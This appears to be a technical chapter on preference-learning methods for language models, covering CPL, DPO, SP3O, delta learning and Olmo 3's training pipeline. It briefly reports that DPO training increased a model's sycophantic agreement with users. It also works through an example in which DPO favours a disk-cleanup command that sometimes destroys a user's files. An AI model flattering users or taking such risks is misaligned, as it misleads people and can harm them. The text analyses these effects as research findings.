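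"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step segments and labels that a program generated from regret. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policy worked from camera images, CPL roughly matched a method that first learns a reward, but it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

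CPL's results were mixed on four datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences each. It scored 109 against 89 for the reward-based method on one dataset, but 48 against 72 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the dataset where CPL scored lower didn't follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance. That explanation is plausible, but it implies that CPL's advantage depends on how people label.

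### DPO one token at a time

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss for a sequence of tokens. When the action fixes the next state, as in plain text generation, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

If we add this up over a whole answer, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The value at the end is zero, so the sum is $R(\tau)-V^*(s_0)$. Both answers start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when we compare them, just as $\beta\log Z$ did in the one-step derivation.

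In the ice example, answer A again begins with "Water", and B and C with "Ice". With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, $\beta=1$, and the original $\mu$, the log-ratios under the best policy are:

| Answer | First word | Rest of the answer | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 2 |
| B | −0.53 | +0.50 | −0.03 | 1 |
| C | −0.53 | −0.50 | −1.03 | 0 |

Every sum is 1.03 below the reward. "Ice" gets a negative score because the answers that follow it are worse on average, and B then recovers almost all of that loss. A token's score is therefore its advantage, which measures how much the token improves the prospects for the whole answer.

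Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management". The model's log-ratios changed for the altered words but hardly changed for the rest. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative, and a few examples can't show how often the model assigns credit correctly.

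They also tested whether searching for answers that are probable under the DPO policy works like searching for answers with a high reward. Keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step, instead of one, raised win rates by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the answers much longer and worse, which looks like over-optimisation.

The comparisons determine only the sums, and the split between tokens depends on other answers with the same opening. If nobody compared C with the others, the score for "Ice" would be partly a guess. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) also finds that DPO spreads the reward for a response over its tokens, but assumes from the start that this reward is a weighted sum of token rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a variant, TDPO, that controls the distance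 from $\mu$ at every token instead of only for the whole response.

### When the environment involves chance

The cancellation fails when the same action can lead to different states. A search engine may return a good page or a bad one, a user may reply in many ways, and a robot's foot may slip. The log-ratio for an action then depends on the *average* value of the next state, while the trajectory contains only the state that actually occurred. The sum becomes

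$$R(\tau)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t\Big[V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\,V^*(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The last sum measures luck. It usually differs between two trajectories, so it doesn't cancel.

Consider an agent that has to free some disk space. In the first step it chooses a quick command or a careful one, and in the second it reports the result. The careful command always leads to a reward of 1. The quick one leads to a reward of 3 nine times out of ten, but otherwise destroys the user's files, for a reward of −30. Its average reward is therefore −0.3. Suppose $\mu$ chooses each command half the time, $\beta=1$, and labellers compare complete runs by their outcomes.

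| Policy | Share of quick commands | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 50% | 0.35 |
| Best policy | 21% | 0.72 |
| DPO | 79% | −0.03 |

DPO's implicit reward depends only on the agent's actions, so it can't distinguish a lucky run from an unlucky one. It fits the overall win rate of the quick command, which beats the careful one in 79% of comparisons. Making the damage a hundred times worse wouldn't change that win rate, because runs that destroy files already lose every time. Comparing two quick runs doesn't help either, since both have the same implicit reward.

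RLHF can do better because its reward model can score what happened after the command, and its second stage averages over many runs. But the reward model has to learn how bad the disaster is, and nearly unanimous labels contain little information about that. If it scored the disaster at −10 instead of −30, the quick command would appear worth 1.7 on average, and RLHF would favour it too. Knox and colleagues prove a similar result for labellers who judge outcomes without mistakes. If a gamble can win some amount or lose 10, the labels are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, although only the larger prize makes the gamble worth taking.

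One remedy is to have people judge the decision and ignore the outcome. Labellers who judged by regret would choose the careful command 79% of the time, whether or not the quick one worked. CPL, which has the same loss as DPO for these runs, would then find the best policy. But the labellers would have to know the odds of a disaster and avoid being swayed by the result.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence how people judge chance by changing the wording of a question. They added tunnels to the driving task, each of which sent the van to a random exit, and asked each group of ten people one of three questions. Asking about better decision-making didn't move people significantly towards regret. Asking which path they would prefer "to start with" did, although the researchers had meant it to draw attention to where the van ended up. Wording can evidently shift people's judgements,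 but it is hard to predict which wording will.

Another remedy is to repeat the risky step. If a developer can restore the computer to its earlier state, the agent can run the quick command many times, and the average result will reveal the danger. Developers already score steps of mathematical reasoning similarly, by having the model continue from a step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Repetition is much harder when the next state depends on a real person's reply.

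### Segments without a reward model

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes an algorithm for environments with chance that needs neither a reward model nor a shared starting state. The current policy generates trajectories, and the algorithm cuts them into segments of equal length and pairs the segments at random. Several people compare each pair. If a share $p$ of them prefer the first segment, the estimated difference in value is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The algorithm then makes the actions in the better segment more likely by an amount that depends on this difference, and it limits how much the policy can change, as PPO does. Luck still affects individual pairs, but it averages out over many samples because the method doesn't treat the log-ratios as rewards.

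SP3O assumes that people add up the rewards they see and then estimate how well the same policy would do afterwards. This assumption is less demanding than regret, which requires people to know what the best policy would do. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the estimates are accurate, training on segments changes the policy in the same direction as training on whole trajectories.

Longer segments reduce the effect of a labeller's errors about the future, but leave fewer segments to compare in the same viewing time. If people watch $N$ steps in total, in segments of length $L$, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

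$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1},$$

where $\nu$ is the largest error a labeller makes about the future. With $\gamma=0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term 3.2 times as large and reduces the second from $0.96\nu$ to $0.61\nu$. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the number of steps the labeller could watch, as the formula predicts.

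On three simulated robots, SP3O with at least one of its three segment lengths beat online DPO and two other methods on the longest trajectories. However, a program generated all the labels, using the rewards that the trajectory later earned where a human would have to guess about the future. The program answered each question 50 times. With trajectories of 1,000 steps and segments of 20, each of the 100 updates required 2,250 pairs and 112,500 answers. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

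Even 50 answers per pair can show a finite difference of at most $\log 49$, or about 3.9, so SP3O would still underestimate the harm from the quick command.

Assmus and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, using sentences as segments and a toxicity classifier as the labeller. SP3O beat online DPO and did about as well as P3O, an earlier method that compares whole continuations. As continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two methods slowed down. This task favours segments, because a reader can usually recognise a toxic sentence without the rest of the text.

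### How much one label should cover

Short segments are quicker to judge, and each label concerns fewer actions. Assmus and colleagues argue that short segments also provide more information for the same viewing time, because every comparison gives one bit whatever its length. But a bit from a longer segment can be much more useful. Suppose one policy earns 0.1 more than another at every step. Its single steps win 52.5% of comparisons and its 20-step segments win 88%. By the earlier calculation, identifying the better policy takes about 1,000 labels with single steps and three with 20-step segments, so using the segments reduces what labellers watch from 1,000 steps of each policy to 60.

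This calculation assumes that people judge long segments as accurately as short ones. They may not, because long segments give them more to remember and weigh. A reader can compare two paragraphs carefully, but someone comparing two hour-long agent runs will probably look mainly at the final results.

Short segments also remove context. A clarifying question doesn't answer the user's request, so a labeller who sees only that turn may prefer a confident guess. The question's value becomes clear only when the user's reply leads to a better answer. A labeller who judges by regret could anticipate this, but needs enough expertise to know what a good assistant would do next. Whole trajectories require less foresight because the labeller can see the outcome, but that outcome also reflects luck along the way.

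### Conversations and agent runs

Both difficulties arise in conversations with several turns. If one user asks an easy follow-up and another asks a hard one, the first conversation may end better even though the model's earlier reply was worse. Comparing two replies to the same conversation history removes differences in luck up to that point, but it also turns the task back into a one-step comparison, where the labeller has to guess what each reply would lead to.

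Rafailov and colleagues suggested in 2024 that training with DPO on complete runs could teach agents to explore the web. Their derivation requires each action to determine the next state, which is reasonable for a saved set of pages but not for a live website or a user.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to partly finished reasoning. They argue that people judge an incomplete solution by imagining how it will continue, so its score should depend on what the model that wrote it would probably do next. Their method, RePO, adds a correction to DPO's log-ratios for the difference between that model and the best policy. They report consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks and human preference datasets. Those tasks involve only text that the model writes itself, so they don't test how RePO handles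 unpredictable tools or users.

Direct evidence on long interactions is scarce. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of multi-step preferences for language models. In April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used preferences over multi-turn conversations in training. The human studies of regret used small grids whose rewards researchers had already taught the participants, and the tests of SP3O used no human labels.

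## How language models are trained on comparisons

The expression $\pi=L(D,\mu)$ doesn't specify who compares the answers, which model serves as $\mu$, or how many times a developer applies $L$. The developers of several recent language models get most of their labels from other models, start each stage of training from a new $\mu$, and use automatic checks as well as comparisons. Most of the theory doesn't cover these choices.

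### Comparisons by people

Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless comparisons has about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers from a language model. In one part, labellers chose the more helpful answer. In another, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, and the researchers reversed these choices for training. In Stiennon and colleagues' smaller dataset of summaries, trained labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a more recent public dataset with human labels, covering many tasks and languages.

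An agreement rate of 77% may sound low, but noise alone could produce it. Suppose two labellers have the same rewards and follow the Bradley–Terry model independently. If the better answer wins with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Two labellers would agree 61% of the time on answers A and B in the ice example, and 79% of the time on A and C. They would agree 77% of the time on pairs where the better answer wins 87% of the time. On those pairs, a reward model that always picked the better answer would match a labeller 87% of the time, more often than the labellers match each other.

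The 77% agreement rate could result from labellers wanting different things or from individual labellers choosing inconsistently. Asking the same person to make a comparison twice helps separate these causes. In the small test where people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers, they made the same choice only 68% of the time, so much of the disagreement in data of this kind may be noise.

### Labels from language models

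Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model judge the answers. In UltraFeedback, a widely used procedure, several models answer each prompt, a strong model scores the answers, and the developers turn the scores into pairs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2, a non-profit research institute, scaled up this procedure for its OLMo 2 models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a newer open model, whose developers had a large Qwen3 model score answers against written criteria to improve qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty.

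The criteria can also describe character traits. In 2024 Anthropic described a method in which Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about its values. Claude then wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait, and a preference model learned from the rankings. People chose the traits but didn't compare any answers.

Developers can also teach a model written principles without using comparisons. The Apertus developers used DPO for general quality, but they used self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, to teach the model their charter for how it should behave.

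Labels like these reflect human preference only indirectly. People write the criteria and choose the judge, but each label records how a model applied the criteria to two answers. A single judge is usually more consistent than a crowd, including in its errors. If only some labellers know why ice floats, their combined votes may still put A ahead of C. But if the judge model mistakes C for the correct explanation, it will prefer C almost every time, and collecting more of its labels won't correct the error.

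### Labels from the gap between two models

Delta learning is a cheaper method that needs no judge. A larger model writes one answer, a smaller model writes the other, and the developers label the larger model's answer as better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) applied this method to an 8-billion-parameter model. No model above 3 billion parameters wrote or labelled any of the answers, yet the trained model performed almost as well as one trained with a standard recipe that relied on much stronger models.

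Some of these labels are wrong, because the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. Even so, they fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the larger model gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the smaller one does. Among pairs that contain both $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ is the winner are

$$\frac{p(y)\,q(y')}{p(y')\,q(y)},$$

which is what the Bradley–Terry model gives for the reward $r(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. This is a case of Pukdee and colleagues' result about winners and losers drawn independently. The best policy for this reward is

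$$\pi^*(y)\propto\mu(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The policy therefore starts from $\mu$ and changes in the way that the larger model differs from the smaller one, rather than moving towards the larger model. In the next table, the larger model is worse than $\mu$, and $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Smaller model | Larger model | μ | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
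| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Imitating the larger model would make A less common, but learning from the contrast more than doubles A's share.

The disadvantage is that the reward reflects every difference between the two models, whether or not it matters. If the larger model writes longer answers, for example, training rewards length.

### Olmo 3, from pairs to results

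Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a complete pipeline for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that relies heavily on automatic checks. (A later Ai2 release, which Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced in November 2026, contains only base models, the kind that developers have before any of these stages.)

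For the Think models, the researchers collected 200,000 prompts on mathematics, code, science, safety and general conversation. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected ones. The researchers filtered out preferred answers with problems such as mentions of another developer. They did not filter the rejected answers, because flaws in them may make the contrast more useful.

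The researchers then tested whether the contrast between preferred and rejected answers mattered, using a development version of the 7B model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More supervised training on the preferred answers alone lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The drop is surprising because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, scored 83.2. The researchers suggest that its answers were weaker than the examples the 7B model had already learned from.

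The Instruct dataset has 259,922 prompts. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), about 125,000 of the pairs come from delta learning, 125,000 from a GPT judge, and 10,000 from conversations with several turns. The researchers compared different sources of pairs on a development model, with these averages over nine benchmarks:

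| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 |
| The older OLMo 2 dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer judge, newer models writing the answers | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, always rejecting the worst answer | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

A better judge and better answers alone did not improve results. The researchers think the answers had become so uniformly good that the pairs contained little contrast. Deliberately adding bad answers fixed this, which is consistent with *ActiveUltraFeedback*'s success in pairing strong answers with clearly weaker ones.

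Both main sources of pairs favoured long answers. The preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta learning pairs. The researchers therefore kept chat and multi-turn pairs only if their lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the researchers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves, and the models were better after reinforcement learning. The two conversations in each multi-turn pair differed only in the last turn, so earlier replies couldn't affect the comparison.

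The next table shows how the scores of the 32B models changed from supervised fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning. MATH and AIME 2025 are sets of math problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 |
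| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 |
| IFEval | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 |

DPO had its largest effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, but it also greatly improved the Instruct model's mathematics. It had no effect on following precise instructions and slightly lowered the Instruct model's safety score. The Think model gained less, probably because its supervised training had already included more than two million worked examples.

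The researchers tested all four combinations of using or skipping DPO, the preference stage, and the reinforcement learning that came after it on the 7B Think model. The average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 with supervised training alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. DPO added about two points even when reinforcement learning followed, though each figure comes from a single run.

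The preference stage also unintentionally increased sycophantic agreement, in which the model goes along with what a user claims. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the delta learning pairs produced more of it than training only on the judged pairs. This may be because Qwen3 32B agrees with users more often than Qwen3 0.6B does. The log-ratio of their probabilities would then reward agreement even though the prompts contain no request for it.

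Such effects are hard to find by reading the data. Ai2 quotes Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, as saying that a preference dataset is "effectively 'programming' the model", but with instructions that people can't simply inspect and debug. Goodfire could study the problem because Ai2 publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers, along with checkpoints saved during training. This kind of investigation is much harder when a developer releases only the finished model's weights.

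### Which model serves as μ

In ordinary DPO, $\mu$ is a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of the stage. Developers begin that stage from quite different models. The two pipelines already described show this, as does *Thomson* (2026), which covers a model adapted from an existing one.

| Pipeline | DPO stage | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, Think | Offline DPO | Weighted average of two supervised checkpoints |
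| *Thomson* | Broad preferences | Merged checkpoint from continued pretraining |
| *Thomson* | Agent tasks | Result of the broad stage |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B | Offline DPO | Model after reinforcement learning |
| *Apertus 1.5*, 70B | Online DPO | Result of offline DPO |

The averages are taken over the models' parameters. For Olmo 3, the researchers trained two supervised models with different learning rates and averaged their parameters to get $\mu$. Neither training run produced this $\mu$ directly, but the theory still applies because it requires only that $\mu$ assign probabilities to answers.

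Changing $\mu$ between stages matters more. Suppose a developer optimises a reward $r_1$ with penalty $\beta_1$, then takes the result as the new reference and optimises $r_2$ with penalty $\beta_2$. If both stages reach their optimum, the final policy is

$$\pi_2(y)\propto\mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\right).$$

The second penalty keeps the policy close to the result of the first stage, so nothing limits its total distance from the original $\mu$.

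Developers choose the order of the stages carefully, although the formula also implies that it makes no difference. The Thomson developers put DPO before reinforcement learning because a model can learn things like its identity and output format more efficiently from preference data. For Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning came first.

Order matters, probably because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. In the 7B Think model, DPO raised the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 32 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reward. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes preference training as refining behaviour "within an already reachable region". The 32-attempt results fit this description only if the region includes answers that the model gives very rarely.

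### Comparisons beside automatic checks

For many tasks a program can check an answer without anyone comparing it with another. Training on such checks is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Ai2's researchers used 104,869 prompts for this stage of the Think models:

| Task | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | A program compares the result with the known answer |
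| Precise instructions | 30,186 | Programs check every constraint in the prompt |
| Code | 23,110 | The code runs against a set of tests |
| General conversation | 21,387 | A language model gives a score from 0 to 1 |

For some conversation prompts, the judging model also receives a reference answer. It scores one answer at a time, so this part of the training uses ratings rather than comparisons. Comparisons remove differences between people's personal rating scales, but this advantage matters less when the same model does all the scoring.

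An automatic check is usually more reliable than a labeller but distinguishes less finely between answers. In the ice example, a check for the correct explanation would give A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. If the policy wrote A, B, C and C, training would make A and B more likely by the same amount, although B takes a long detour. A learner can prefer A only if somebody compares A with B or writes a rule against detours. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt provides no training signal, and Ai2's researchers leave those groups of answers out.

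Comparisons aren't strictly necessary for tasks where answers can be checked reliably. Ai2's researchers also trained a base model on mathematics problems with no supervised examples or preference pairs, and its scores on new competition problems rose sharply. When they gave random rewards as a control, the scores stayed flat or fell.

But training on checks alone can worsen a model's performance on whatever the checks don't measure. When the researchers trained only on precise instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in conversation prompts with judged rewards prevented most of this decline. Even with the mixture, the Instruct model lost about ten of the 27 points it had gained on AlpacaEval from DPO. When the researchers extended the Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, its score on a harder test of following precise instructions rose from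 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell by another five points.

Computing requirements also affect how developers divide the work. Reinforcement learning requires the policy to keep generating new answers, and Olmo 3 Think's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Training the 32B model used 20 groups of processors to generate answers and only eight groups to train on them. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids the computation needed to generate new answers.

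### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Public documents about the strongest models are much less specific. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says post-training aimed to make the model's behaviour match the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and act. It also says crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic used nearly the same wording for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

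People therefore still make comparisons for Anthropic. The card's sections on training and crowd workers don't specify how many they make, whether Anthropic trains a reward model on them, or how much weight they get relative to labels from models. On its page about the constitution, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it wants all other training to be consistent with it. This suggests that the constitution should take precedence over a labeller's choice that contradicts it, but doesn't explain how training would achieve that.

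OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, and work by vendors and experienced professionals. It doesn't mention preference comparisons, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them, because the template covers the content of the data, not training methods. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The grader could be a fixed rule, a judging model or a reward model trained on people's choices.

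The open pipelines provide only limited evidence for filling these gaps, because they produce weaker models. In 2026 the newsletter Interconnects discussed what it would take to bring "an Olmo-style recipe to the frontier", and reviewed the recipes of larger open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.6. Olmo 3 shows that preference training can work with almost no human labels, but not how common the practice is among the largest developers.

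### Which results still apply

Some of the theory applies better to model-generated labels than to human ones. Delta learning pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which can't be assumed of labels from a crowd of people. Preference cycles and neglected minority views also matter less when one judge gives every score, since scores always put the answers in a consistent order. These problems arise again when a developer decides whose values the judge should apply.

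The guarantees about coverage are harder to carry over. Most assume that the pairs come from $\mu$, but Qwen models wrote nearly all the delta learning pairs for Olmo 3. An answer that is common under $\mu$ may therefore be rare in $D$, and DPO's loss doesn't control its probability. OLMo 2's developers included answers from their own model in their pairs. In their online stage, the Apertus developers kept only the prompts from Ai2's Instruct dataset and had the current policy write new answers. This keeps the comparisons close to what the policy does, although the labels still depend on a judge.

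The exact solutions assume that training reaches its optimum, but developers deliberately stop before that. Ai2's researchers made one pass through the preference data and tuned the dataset's size. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics continued to improve. This plateau makes more sense if extra data mainly pushes the policy further from $\mu$ than if DPO is simply estimating a reward, since more pairs of the same kind should make that estimate more accurate. Extra data would push the policy in this way when most prompts have a single pair and the labels give no finite best fit. In that case, the formula for $\pi^*$ shows only the direction in which training moves the policy, not the final policy.

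The objective is also different in the reinforcement learning stage. Ai2's researchers removed the KL penalty, a step they describe as common practice, and report that this didn't cause over-optimisation. Without the penalty, $\mu$ is only a starting point, and limits on the size of each update, a varied mixture of tasks and the decision to stop have to replace it. Removing the penalty is riskier for the fifth of the prompts where a language model gives the score than for those where a program checks the answer.

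People also compare finished models, which the formal setup leaves out. Ai2's researchers trained many candidates, tried them on their own questions, and sometimes chose a model with slightly lower benchmark scores because they preferred its answers. A few people made these choices, which are not recorded in $D$ but may reflect human preference more directly than any of the 259,922 pairs.
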